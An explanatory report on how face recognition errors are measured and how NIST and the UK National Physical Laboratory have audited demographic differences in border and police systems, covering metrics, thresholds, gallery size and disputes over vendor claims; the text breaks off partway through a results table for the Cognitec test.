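# Audits of demographic error in border and police face recognition, and their lessons for evaluating frontier AI

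## How face recognition errs and how its errors are counted

Face recognition software estimates how alike two faces are. Border agencies use it to check that a traveller is the person in the passport photo. Police use it to identify people in CCTV stills, street-camera footage and photos that officers take on their phones. Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues began work on it in the mid-1960s, using facial landmarks that people marked by hand. The current generation dates from 2014, when researchers at Facebook trained a neural network on about a thousand photos each of 4,030 people. Over the next decade most suppliers replaced their hand-crafted methods with neural networks. The software is now very accurate with good photos. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, reports that when the leading algorithms of 2023 searched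 12 million police mugshots, 99.9% of searches returned the right person.

Face recognition still makes errors, and it makes them more often for some groups than for others. In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory, found that algorithms had more trouble recognising women than men, and young people than older ones. Researchers call a difference in error rate between groups defined by sex, age, race or region of birth a demographic differential. People who study AI assurance (evidence, gathered and checked, that justifies a stated degree of confidence in a system) look to this field for lessons on testing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They do so because outside testers have worked in the field for two decades, with agreed error measures and with data that developers never see. The National Academies also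 credit NIST's 2019 evaluation with prompting vendors to collect more training data and reduce the differences between groups.

### From a photo to a match

The software starts with a detector, which finds the face in an image, then rotates, crops and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 or 256 pixels on a side. Pores and individual hairs disappear at that size. A neural network then converts the square into a list of numbers, called the template, through many layers of arithmetic. Developers train the network on photos labelled by identity, from tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, so that photos of the same person produce similar templates and photos of different people produce different ones. The finished network is not tied to particular people and converts any face it receives, usually one absent from its training data. Developers rarely train it on images from the place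 where a customer will install it.

A comparator then treats two templates as points in a space of many dimensions and measures the distance or angle between them. Points close together get a high similarity score. The system's owner sets a threshold, often on the vendor's advice, and the system declares a match when the score reaches it.

Each developer chooses its own scale for the score, so the score is not a probability, though people often misread it as one. The National Academies list ranges from 0 to 1, from 2 to 3 and from 0 to 19,000. A 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives 0.6 as the threshold in some police live systems, which does not mean "60% sure". In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, the NIST report on demographic effects (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), one algorithm needed a threshold of about 1.59 to hold false alarms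 among white men to three searches in a thousand, and another needed about 1,637.

Since every score comes from two faces, the age, sex and race of both people can affect it. Software that guesses someone's sex or age from a single photo performs a different task, so its errors are weak evidence of how accurate face recognition is.

Face recognition systems compare faces in two ways. Verification (1:1) compares two photos, as at a passport gate. Identification (1:N) searches for one photo, the probe, in a gallery of N stored people. When the gallery holds people the police are looking for, they call it a watchlist. British police run identification in three forms. Live facial recognition (LFR) compares passers-by with a watchlist in real time. Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) searches a database with an earlier image, such as a CCTV still. In operator-initiated facial recognition (OIFR),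 an officer photographs a person with a phone and runs the search on the spot.

### The error rates

The international standard for biometric tests, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), defines separate measures for verification and identification. Most of the evidence on demographic differentials is reported using four of these measures. In the table, T is the threshold.

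| Rate | What the tester counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Scores at or above T | 1:1 comparisons of two different people |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Scores below T | 1:1 comparisons of the same person |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Searches that return anyone at or above T | Searches for people who are not in the gallery |
| True positive identification rate (TPIR) | Searches that return the right person | Searches for people who are in the gallery |

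FPIR counts searches, so a search that returns five wrong faces counts once. The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, equals 1 − TPIR. Grother and colleagues prefer to report misses because readers stop noticing differences between percentages in the high nineties. For example, a fall in TPIR from 98.5% to 97% doubles the number of people the system misses, even though the change looks small.

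The tester's choice of whom to pair can change the false match rate (FMR) a good deal. Tests used to pair strangers at random, and Grother and colleagues show that this understates the risk, since a young woman's face will rarely resemble an old man's. An impostor would borrow a passport from somebody of the same sex, age and background. An FMR therefore means little unless the tester reports how people were paired.

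The other choice is whether to count people whose faces the system never compares because it has no usable image. ISO/IEC excludes these failures from FNMR but includes them in a broader measure, the false reject rate. Suppose a camera fails to get a usable image of 5% of a group, and the algorithm wrongly rejects 1% of the rest. The group's FNMR is 1%, but nearly 6% of its members fail at the gate. An audit of the algorithm alone would miss most of these failures.

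### What the threshold trades

Raising the threshold reduces false matches, because fewer pairs of strangers score that high, but it also rejects more genuine pairs. Lowering it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors, because in practice the scores of genuine pairs and of strangers overlap. For one algorithm in the tests by Grother and colleagues, lowering the false positive identification rate (FPIR) to 1 in 10,000 raised the miss rate to about half of all searches.

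Which error matters more depends on the use. At a passport gate, a false non-match makes the traveller try again or queue for an officer, while a false match lets an impostor through. In a police search, a false positive can lead to a false accusation or a detention, while a miss means the police lose a lead.

Nearly all systems apply one threshold to everybody, which makes differentials difficult to correct. Grother and colleagues give the example of an owner who wants an FMR of 1 in 5,000 and sets the threshold on data from group X. An audit later finds that group Y has an FMR of 1 in 1,000 at the same threshold. The owner can raise the threshold until Y meets the target, but then the system rejects more genuine users in both groups, and X gains only an FMR lower than the target. The owner might reasonably leave the threshold alone if members of Y rarely appear, as with elderly people at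 a nightclub.

Setting a separate threshold for each group would require the gate to read the traveller's group from the passport and look up the matching threshold. Grother and colleagues discount this solution, partly because passports that brought a lower threshold would become more attractive to steal and sell.

Many academic papers set a separate threshold for each group so that all groups have the same FMR, then compare the groups' FNMR. Hardly any real system works that way, and the method hides the difference in false match rates between groups. A fair report gives both error rates for each group at one common threshold.

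Some police searches use no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say fifty, whether or not the right person is in the gallery. FPIR is therefore always 100% for every group, and ISO/IEC calls the measure meaningless for such systems. Whether anyone is wrongly identified depends on the person who reviews the list.

### What a large gallery does

A small false match rate grows quickly when one probe meets many stored faces. Take a search for somebody who is not in the gallery, and suppose the system runs it as N separate 1:1 comparisons, each independent of the others. The chance that one comparison produces no false match is 1 − FMR. The chance that all N produce none is (1 − FMR)^N. The chance of at least one false match is what remains:

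FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With 100,000 photos in the gallery and an FMR of one in a million, FPIR is about 9.5%. For a group whose FMR is ten times higher, it is about 63%. With the same two FMRs, the gap between the groups' FPIRs would be very different at other gallery sizes.

| Photos in gallery | FPIR at FMR of 1 in 1,000,000 | FPIR at FMR of 1 in 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10.0 |
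| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 9.6 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | 6.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | 99.995% | 1.6 |

The ratio between the groups' error rates shrinks as the gallery grows because no rate can exceed 100%. An auditor who tested only with the largest gallery and reported only the ratio would find a modest difference between the groups, even if the algorithm's underlying false match rates differed tenfold.

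Few owners would accept an FPIR of 63%, so they raise the threshold as the gallery grows. For small rates the formula reduces to FMR = FPIR/N, so an owner who wants false alarms in one search in a hundred, with a million people in the gallery, needs an FMR of one in a hundred million. Verification systems typically aim for an FMR between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand. The threshold does not have to rise much to meet the stricter target, because the highest score among strangers increases slowly as a gallery grows. The National Academies compare this to height: the tallest of 10,000 people is taller than the tallest of 1,000, but not by much. Identical twins are an exception, because current algorithms cannot tell them apart. They make up about 0.4% of US births, so a large enough gallery will contain the twin of someone the police search for.

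The formula is also only an approximation, because comparisons that share a probe are not independent. ISO/IEC accepts the calculation only where testers have checked it against the error rates they observed. It fails for algorithms that, instead of running N comparisons, sort the gallery into a tree or similar structure and examine only part of it, or that adjust scores based on the other faces stored. With such algorithms, FPIR can stay flat as the gallery grows, while misses increase because look-alikes push the right person down the list. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running table of results by group, warns that the model does not apply to these algorithms and that testers must measure their demographic effects in actual 1:N searches. So the 63% above shows what can happen but is not a forecast for any particular police system.

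### Why the two errors have different causes

A false negative happens when two photos of the same person look too different to match. Ageing and injury can cause this, but many false negatives come from poor photography, such as blur, bad light, a turned head, or a hand or sunglasses covering part of the face. Poor photography can also produce a demographic differential even when the algorithm is not at fault. A camera that exposes for a bright background leaves dark skin underexposed, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle.

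The group disadvantaged by false negatives changes with the type of photo, which is the best sign that the photos affect these errors. In NIST's tests, Black Americans had among the lowest false negative rates in standardised mugshots, while people born in Africa had some of the highest in hurried border photos. Grother and colleagues looked through the border images and saw underexposed dark-skinned faces, often against bright backgrounds. They did not measure contrast or brightness, so underexposure is a likely but unproven explanation.

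False positives arise mainly because two people, such as relatives, look alike to the algorithm, and a sharper photo does not change that. An algorithm can also give generally higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another, so a threshold that suits the second group lets through too many false matches in the first. One possible reason, according to NIST, is that the training data contain too few faces from the first group. Image faults play a smaller part. The National Academies mention false matches from extreme overexposure, very low resolution and similar thick-framed glasses, and say that those caused by glasses have become less common in recent algorithms.

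False negatives and false positives therefore need different remedies. Better lighting, a camera that adjusts to the face and a second attempt all reduce false negatives, but they do little for a person who resembles somebody on a watchlist. Protecting that person from a false match takes a better algorithm, a higher threshold or a careful human check.

### Unequal errors and unequal exposure

An error rate measures how often the system errs per scan, so it doesn't reflect how often each group is scanned. Suppose two groups of equal size have the same false positive identification rate, 1 in 10,000, and that police cameras scan the first group 100,000 times and the second 400,000 times. If nobody scanned is on the watchlist, the system will wrongly flag about 10 people in the first group and about 40 in the second. Members of the second group face four times the risk even though the algorithm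 is equally accurate for both. Where police use the cameras can therefore matter as much as the software. British police scanned 4.6 million faces with live facial recognition in 2024, according to POST.

Exposure also depends on who is in the gallery. False matches occur mostly between people of the same sex, age and background, so a group with a high FMR has more false positives when the gallery holds many of its members. NIST notes that demographic effects grow when the affected group appears in both the gallery and the searches. Suppose that, in the same gallery of 100,000, the higher FMR of 1 in 100,000 applies only when both people belong to the affected group, and the FMR for all other pairs is 1 in a million. If the group makes up a tenth of the gallery, a search for a member who is not listed has a 17% chance of a false positive. If the gallery were built from different arrest or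 custody records and the group made up half of it, the chance would be 42% with the same algorithm and threshold.

The two problems can compound each other. POST reports that Amnesty International argued in 2023 that biased technology will make matters worse wherever racial discrimination already occurs. An audit of error rates can test whether the technology is biased, but testing whether it worsens existing discrimination requires records of deployments, watchlists and stops.

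The number of people scanned also affects how a given FPIR looks. If a camera scans 100,000 people at an FPIR of 1 in 10,000 and correctly identifies eight wanted people, it also produces about ten false alerts. Those false alerts are about 0.01% of scans but more than half of all alerts, so an operator and a critic can truthfully cite very different error rates for the same results.

### Three kinds of evaluation

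ISO/IEC divides performance tests into three types, which differ in how much of the real system they include and how much the tester controls.

A technology evaluation runs algorithms on a stored collection of images. Developers may see samples beforehand, but the test must use sequestered data, which they have never seen. Because the collection is fixed, anyone who holds it can repeat the test with the same result and test many algorithms under identical conditions. The result depends on who is in the photos and how they were taken, and it doesn't show how an algorithm will perform with the customer's own camera.

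In a scenario evaluation, volunteers use a complete system, including the camera, in a mock-up of the intended setting. This can reveal camera errors, such as a photo that cuts off a traveller's face at the forehead. The tester knows who each volunteer is and so can see every error. But volunteers are rarely a representative sample, and the ISO/IEC standard warns that a test may under-represent some groups, such as people with disabilities. The standard also requires a realistic gap in time between the stored photo and the new one, because faces change.

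Small samples also limit what a test can establish, especially about false matches. When a tester sees no errors in M independent trials, the usual rule of thumb puts the true rate below about 3/M, with 95% confidence. Five hundred volunteers make 124,750 different pairs, so a test with no false matches supports at best a claim that FMR is below about 1 in 40,000. Even that is optimistic, because each face appears in many pairs and the pairs are therefore not independent. Measuring rates near one in a million requires a large stored collection of face images.

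An operational evaluation measures a system in real use, on the people who pass through it. It comes closest to what the public experiences but gives the tester the least control. Conditions vary between sites in unrecorded ways, so a repeat test may give different results. A harder problem is establishing the ground truth, which is who each person was, independently of the system. Officers who stop someone after an alert can check the person's identity and log a false positive. But the log has no entry for a wanted person who passes the camera without triggering an alert, so testers cannot calculate the true positive identification rate (TPIR) for any group from alerts alone.

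## NIST's tests of vendors' algorithms

Much of the evidence on demographic differentials comes from NIST's long-running Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), formerly the Face Recognition Vendor Test, in which NIST tests algorithms that vendors submit. Vendors advertise their rankings, and campaigners quote the findings against them. Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher who founded the campaign group the Algorithmic Justice League, called the benchmarks "gold standards for the industry", according to IAPP's *This little known facial recognition accuracy test has big influence*.

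### How the programme works

Any developer in the world can submit an algorithm for testing, free of charge. Developers give NIST working software but no source code or training data, so they keep their trade secrets. NIST staff run the software on withheld photos from government files, so developers cannot tune their algorithms to them. Developers agree to publication, and NIST lists each algorithm's results under the developer's name and a version number.

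The 1:1 test has run continuously since 2017. NIST's first report on it, *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017), promised updates whenever new algorithms, photo collections or analyses arrived. By February 2024 developers had entered 560 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Accura Scan reports strong face biometric accuracy results across NIST categories*. A vendor with a poor result can submit a better version, and a buyer can look up the results for the version on offer. Grother (2026) points out in *Face Recognition* that a good score does not certify an algorithm. NIST measures performance and leaves approval and purchasing to others.

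The headline measure NIST chooses affects what vendors try to improve. For searches, Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* describes this measure as the share of listed people an algorithm misses when the threshold limits the false positive identification rate (FPIR) to 0.003. A vendor can rise in that ranking without making its false positive rates more equal across demographic groups. Grother and colleagues recognised this problem in 2019. NIST had been giving 1:1 developers their results by demographic group since 2017, hoping they would close the gaps, but developers still had a prime incentive to reduce misses overall. NIST therefore planned to report accuracy in a way that would encourage developers to equalise false positive rates.

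### The 2019 demographic study

The study that made the programme famous outside the industry appeared in December 2019. Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections:

- police mugshots
- portraits of people applying for immigration benefits
- visa photos
- photos of travellers entering the country

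The first three collections mostly met photographic standards, while the border photos were taken in a hurry and varied in quality. Only the mugshots were labeled by race. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth as a stand-in for race and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

NIST measured false matches by pairing strangers of the same sex, age group and national origin. Its *Annex 08* (2019) notes that such pairs still differ in traits the data do not record, such as height and hair colour.

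False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor below 3. In the good-quality application photos, people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest false match rates. Rates were slightly lower for South Asians and Central Americans, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times the rate of men, and the oldest adults and youngest children had higher rates than the middle-aged. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and African Americans and Asians also had elevated rates.

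Some algorithms developed in China produced few false matches among East Asian faces, sometimes fewer than among white faces. They processed the same photos as the other algorithms, so the photos alone cannot explain why others produced more false matches among East Asian faces. The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers trained on more East Asian faces, but Grother and colleagues had no access to the training data and did not try to establish causes.

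One anomaly suggests caution about the most extreme ratios. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, reports in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that one of the most accurate 1:1 algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for people born in Somalia but 0.07% for those born in neighbouring Ethiopia. The association suspects labelling errors or differences in how the photos were taken. Labelling errors can produce such a result because, if one person appears in the files under two identities, a correct match counts as a false one. But the broader pattern holds across many countries and algorithms, so a fault in the Somali records would not invalidate it.

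NIST tested searches on a single FBI collection of 1.6 million mugshots. According to its *Annex 16*, it set each algorithm's thresholds so that 0.3%, 3% or 30% of searches for white men who were not in the gallery returned a candidate match. It then measured error rates for other groups at the same thresholds. When it announced the study, NIST reported that African American women had higher false positive rates than other groups.

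Grother and colleagues could detect no false positive differential in some search algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia. They also singled out NEC-3, from the Japanese company NEC, which was on many measures the most accurate algorithm they had tested. Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks supplied algorithms with stable false positive rates. A search algorithm can use the gallery to correct its scores. For example, if a probe scores highly against many stored faces, the software can treat those scores as inflated and lower them. A 1:1 algorithm cannot do this, so the finding does not carry over to a 1:1 system from the same company, such as one at a passport gate.

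### Summarising the differences in one number

The 2019 study came with more than 1,200 pages of charts. Grother and colleagues refused to average results across algorithms, which they compared to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. Buyers still need a way to compare algorithms, so in July 2022 NIST published a second report, NISTIR 8429, on how to summarise a single algorithm's differences in error rates between demographic groups.

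The current 1:1 table, which NIST last updated on 5 March 2025, applies several such measures. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000, and then compares groups defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Three of the measures matter most. For groups with error rates x₁ to xₙ:

- **Worst to best** is the highest rate divided by the lowest.
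- **Worst to geometric mean** is the highest rate divided by (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n). The geometric mean suits rates that differ by factors of ten, because the largest ones do not swamp it.
- **The Gini coefficient**, which economists use for income inequality, is based on the average difference between pairs of groups. Dividing that difference by twice the average rate gives a number from 0, when all groups have the same rate, to 1, when one group suffers all the errors.

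Grother reports false match rates for innovatrics_011, an algorithm from the vendor Innovatrics, at the 0.00003 setting. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35 from the same country, the rate is 1 in 24,000 for Poland, 1 in 3,700 for India, 1 in 2,600 for Mexico, 1 in 1,600 for Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 for Ghana. The table below gives the three measures for these five groups and for two made-up algorithms, P and Q.

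| Algorithm | False matches per 100,000 comparisons, by group | Worst to best | Worst to geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| innovatrics_011 | 4, 27, 38, 63, 65 | 15.5 | 2.3 | 0.40 |
| P | 1, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.29 |
| Q | 1, 1, 1, 10 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.69 |

P is worse than Q for two of the four groups and no better for the other two. Yet the two algorithms have the same worst-to-best ratio, and the other two measures make P look much fairer. All three measures describe how evenly errors are spread across groups, so an algorithm can score well by having similarly high error rates for most groups. Readers therefore need to see the error rates as well.

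The five innovatrics_011 groups are all young men, so they also understate the full spread of the algorithm's false match rates. NIST's guide to the search results, *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, gives a rate of about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, more than 400 times the overall rate of 1 in 33,000 that the threshold is meant to produce.

Vendors can choose the comparison that makes them look best. In July 2022 the Israeli company Corsight AI announced equal false match rates for men and women across NIST's Black and white test groups. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* gives Corsight's scores from the same round. The worst group's rate was 1.01 times the geometric mean for false non-matches, which is close to perfect equality, but 20.63 times for false matches. Both the announcement and the scores can be accurate, because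 the scores cover more groups. Idemia said that year that its algorithm was more than twice as fair as its 20 most accurate competitors, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. "Twice as fair" means little unless the reader knows the measure, since Q is exactly as fair as P on one of the three measures and less than half as fair on the others.

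NIST's table reports the two kinds of error separately, but some researchers prefer to combine them into one score. *Comprehensive Equity Index (CEI)* (2024) describes one such measure, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, which combines the largest difference between groups in FMR with the largest difference in FNMR. The two rates differ so much in size that one can dominate the score. For innovatrics_011, FMR ranges from 0.004% to 0.065%. If FNMR ranged from 1% to 3%, a threefold gap, the FNMR difference would be about 33 times larger in absolute terms and would dominate the score unless the tester weighted the two errors differently.

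The international standard for this kind of measurement, ISO/IEC 19795-10, appeared in 2024. According to NIST, it requires testers to use both the worst-to-geometric-mean ratio and the Gini coefficient. A small test can easily find no errors in one group, which makes the geometric mean zero and the ratio undefined. Requiring these measures also doesn't set a limit on how large a differential is tolerable, and Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had ever formally specified such a limit for any biometric application.

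### What the search results add

NIST also publishes demographic results for searches, which are closer to what police do. Algorithms search a gallery of 727,975 border photos of about 350,000 adults for matches to 858,098 good-quality application photos, according to NIST's December 2025 guide. NIST divides people into eight groups by sex and region of birth (East Asia, South Asia, West Africa or Eastern Europe). The groups differ in size, as they usually do in real galleries, with 94,115 East Asian women but only 10,675 West African women.

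These sizes affect the results, and NIST (2022) extends the gallery formula to mixed groups. For a person from group i, when the rates are small,

FPIRᵢ ≈ FMRᵢ₁n₁ + FMRᵢ₂n₂ + …

where nⱼ is the number of gallery photos from group j and FMRᵢⱼ is the rate at which the algorithm confuses people from groups i and j. False matches between these groups are much rarer than false matches within them, so the sum is close to a group's own false match rate multiplied by its number of gallery photos.

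NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for unlisted East European women returned a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, or about 40%. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. An agency's choice of supplier can therefore greatly affect how much error rates differ between groups.

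Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the gallery, which holds 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women. Dividing by that factor leaves a gap of about 60-fold in the underlying false match rate. The guide also highlights a 19-fold gap for West African women. The gallery holds fewer of them than East European women, so the same adjustment raises their gap to about 50-fold. The two gaps therefore reflect nearly the same weakness in the software, though they look very different in the published table. Because its figures depend on the gallery's makeup, NIST warns against applying them to other galleries. The adjustment also fails for algorithms that do not search by separate 1:1 comparisons.

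In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top performance in the latest round of the search test. The company also described its false positive results as "top tier" for fairness.

### The dispute over what the scores prove

Within weeks of the 2019 study, industry-friendly groups argued that it had cleared the best products. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, found "vanishingly small differences" between groups in the most accurate algorithms. The Security Industry Association stressed NIST's use of the word "undetectable" and noted that the companies behind the best search algorithms included suppliers to the FBI and to US Customs and Border Protection. It also argued that, because anyone can enter the test, many of the poor performers were early prototypes that nobody was likely to buy.

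The association also argued that error rates can be tiny even when the ratios between them are large. In one of its examples, the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men, ten and 2.5 times the rate for white men. This is a reasonable point about a passport gate but a much weaker one about a search, as NIST explains in its guide to people who responded to the 2019 study with "so what?". If those figures were 1:1 rates and a system searched a watchlist of 1,000 people of the same race and sex, a Black woman who was not on the list would have a 63% chance of a false match, and a white man who was not on it about 10%. A higher threshold would lower both figures but would not by itself close the gap.

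The "undetectable" result matters because it shows that a developer can remove the gap from a search algorithm without giving up accuracy. But it covered only a handful of suppliers, tested on mugshots in 2019. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition NIST fake news or old views* complained in 2023 that people still cited the study as evidence of alarming bias in modern products. Algorithms have improved a great deal since the study, and NIST says that some developers have addressed their differentials. Even so, NIST says in its December 2025 guide that leading algorithms, though very accurate, still generally have different error rates for different demographic groups.

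Some campaigners have overstated the case in the other direction. The 2019 study reported wide variation and several exceptions, but Privacy SOS, a site of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts, took it as evidence that algorithms "across the board" were not ready for use.

A better criticism is that NIST's photos are too good. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argue in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* that accuracy on clear, static portraits is a poor guide to accuracy on blurred, badly lit or partly hidden faces in surveillance footage. They add that a gallery of 12 million is small compared with the hundreds of millions of faces that some systems search. Grother and colleagues had stated that they used no internet photos or surveillance video.

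NIST replies that false positives differ between groups even in excellent photos, but the guide concedes that poor quality may widen or narrow the gaps, depending on the algorithm. Grother has since shown examples in which bad images cause false matches. A face only 32 by 24 pixels scored highly against a stranger's, and false matches became more common as heads turned away from the camera. A 2026 Federation of American Scientists report, *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, concludes that gaps in uncontrolled settings may be larger than benchmarks suggest. Academic tests with deliberately degraded photos measure the effect of poor quality on these gaps more directly.

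The groups in the test also only roughly match the people police scan. NIST excludes people born in Britain, France or the United States from its search results, because birthplace is a poor guide to ethnicity in countries with a lot of immigration. The results therefore include no figures for Black or Asian people born in Britain, and a British police force has to assume that results for people born in West Africa or South Asia apply to them.

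The software police use may differ from what NIST tested. Developers submit prototypes, and NIST does not test the finished products built from them. NIST also picks thresholds that allow a fair comparison between algorithms, while a police force picks one to suit its own purpose or uses none. The public can learn little from a supplier's good score unless the force discloses which version and threshold it uses. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory has tested the versions that police run.

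The test also leaves out the person who reviews the matches. The Security Industry Association argued that trained reviewers catch the software's mistakes, and suggested this might be why US police had used the technology for more than a decade without a known wrongful arrest. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In a police search that always returns a fixed list of candidates, Grother treats the algorithm and the human together as the system, so the algorithm's score alone cannot give the system's error rate. The ACLU of Missouri warns that relying solely on test scores can hide deeper problems and overstate how safe the technology is in real life.

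NIST has never claimed that its scores can do this. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it is "incumbent upon the system owner to know their algorithm", and advised owners to measure the accuracy of their deployed algorithm on their own images, with help from a testing laboratory if necessary. The 2025 guide adds that owners can run large batches of searches through the live system offline to collect enough errors to measure. They can also set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate, though this causes more misses.

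## National Physical Laboratory tests of the algorithms British police use

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* that the force had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Ed Bridges, of Cardiff, had brought the case with the campaign group Liberty after the force used its cameras near him in 2017 and 2018. One ground was the public sector equality duty, under which public bodies must consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes. The judges faulted the force for never having checked the software for bias, either itself or through an independent tester, though they did not find that the software was biased. The ruling made something close to NIST's advice, that owners should know their algorithm, a legal duty for the police. The supplier, NEC, had kept its training data confidential, but the judges held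 that such confidentiality does not release a police force from the duty.

As NIST's tests show, an outside tester can measure error rates without seeing the training data. In August 2021 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, won Home Office funding for such a test. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, carried it out for the Met and South Wales Police. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) supplied the kind of check that the court in *Bridges* had found missing, though it does not mention the case. NPL has since tested three more algorithms on the same data. The volunteers in the data describe their own ethnicity in British census categories, so the results cover Black and Asian people born in Britain, whom NIST leaves out of its search results.

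### One set of faces for every test

The laboratory collected its data in July and August 2022, alongside four live police deployments in central London and one in Cardiff. It recruited about 400 people, most of them through agencies that supply film extras, and the Met added police cadets aged 12 to 18. Staff photographed each person as a custody officer would, then with a police phone and ordinary cameras, and the volunteers took selfies. The volunteers also walked past the police cameras among shoppers, usually ten times each, and staff scanned a barcode to log each pass. The laboratory kept the video and can replay it through any live face recognition system.

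*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory's report on the software used for the national police database, lists 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 53 Asian women, 45 Asian men, 82 white women and 86 white men among its volunteers, along with 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity.

Searching a gallery of only about 400 faces would be too easy a test, so the Met supplied some 180,000 custody photos of about 116,000 other people as filler. The filler has roughly 30,000 photos for each combination of sex and the three main ethnic groups, so its makeup does not favour any of them. The Met had never used a live watchlist of more than 10,000 faces, so for live systems the laboratory scales the false positive rate down in proportion to a realistic watchlist size.

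The photos are easier for the software to match than most police images. Photographers generally took a second picture if the first was blurred or the person's eyes were shut. Each volunteer's gallery photo was taken on or near the same day as the photo compared with it, which removes the effect of ageing. Mansfield acknowledged both points and suggested further tests on poorer images.

To compare groups, the laboratory works out an error rate for each volunteer and averages the rates within each group. It then uses Welch's t-test for two groups, or analysis of variance for three or more, to calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If that probability is below 5%, the laboratory calls the difference statistically significant. It doesn't correct for running many tests, so a few of its weaker findings may be due to chance.

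A greater risk is that the test misses a real difference. The first three reports call a system "equitable" if it meets any one of these conditions:

- the groups' error rates do not differ at all
- the difference is not statistically significant
- the difference has no practical consequence for the people affected

The second condition makes a small test more likely to end in a favourable verdict. If none of the 60 Black women triggers a false match, up to about 5% of Black women could still be prone to one, by the rule of thumb for tests without errors. Sending the same 60 women past the camera ten times each adds less information than it seems to, because false matches cluster in particular people. In the NEC test, one volunteer's photos scored highly against five strangers, and Mansfield could not find out why.

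### NEC NeoFace

The first test covered NeoFace V4, which the Met and South Wales Police used for all three kinds of search. When the laboratory searched the gallery with still photos, the correct person ranked first every time, in every demographic group. Neither force applied a threshold to these searches, so this result measures only misses, not whether some groups had closer look-alikes among the candidates.

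The live test was harder, and at NEC's default threshold of 0.6 the system recognised volunteers on 89% of passes. It gave 12 false alerts in about 4,000 passes against the filler gallery, which scales to about 1 in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000. Earlier versions had a recognition rate of about 72% and a false alert rate of about 1 in 1,000, with smaller watchlists. The 89% was partly due to relaxed rules on which faces the software would process. Under the stricter rules, it recognised volunteers on 85% of passes, with slightly fewer false alerts.

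Mansfield judged the system equitable by sex and ethnicity at a face-match threshold of 0.6, but two of the results behind this judgement were borderline. One was that the system recognised Black women on 83% of passes and everyone else on 90%. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 5.1% of the time, just above the 5% limit for statistical significance.

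The other concerns false alerts. At a threshold of 0.6, seven volunteers triggered one, four of them Asian and three Black. Mansfield found that this imbalance was not statistically significant. Yet white volunteers made 45% of the passes, so if ethnicity made no difference, the chance that all seven would be Asian or Black is under 2%. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparison was chosen after the result was known. But at 0.56, 22 Black, eight Asian and three white volunteers triggered false alerts, and that difference was significant. The difference probably persists at 0.6, where errors are too rare for a test of 400 people to reveal it. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above where possible, which is good advice whether or not the difference persists, since it makes false alerts rare for everyone.

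Some of the differences had little to do with the algorithm. The system recognised people under 21 on 84% of passes, significantly less often than older people. Most of the under-21s were cadets who came on the most crowded day. On that day the system recognised people shorter than 170 cm on 77% of passes and taller people on 91%, probably because the crowd hid shorter people from the camera.

Computer Weekly reported that both forces reaffirmed their commitment to the technology after the study. It said the study found no statistically significant difference between groups at certain settings, which is accurate but easy to misread as a finding that no difference exists.

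### Cognitec and the national database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photos, and police across the UK run about 25,000 face searches on it each month. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned a test of its search software in winter 2023 and published the results on 4 December 2025. The software was version 5.5 of FaceVACS-DBScan, from the German company Cognitec.

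With no threshold, the right photo came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Demographic differences appeared when the laboratory applied a threshold and searched for people who were not in the gallery. The table gives the false positive identification rate (FPIR) in those searches, with the overall true positive identification rate (TPIR) in the top row.

| | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
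| TPIR, everyone | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
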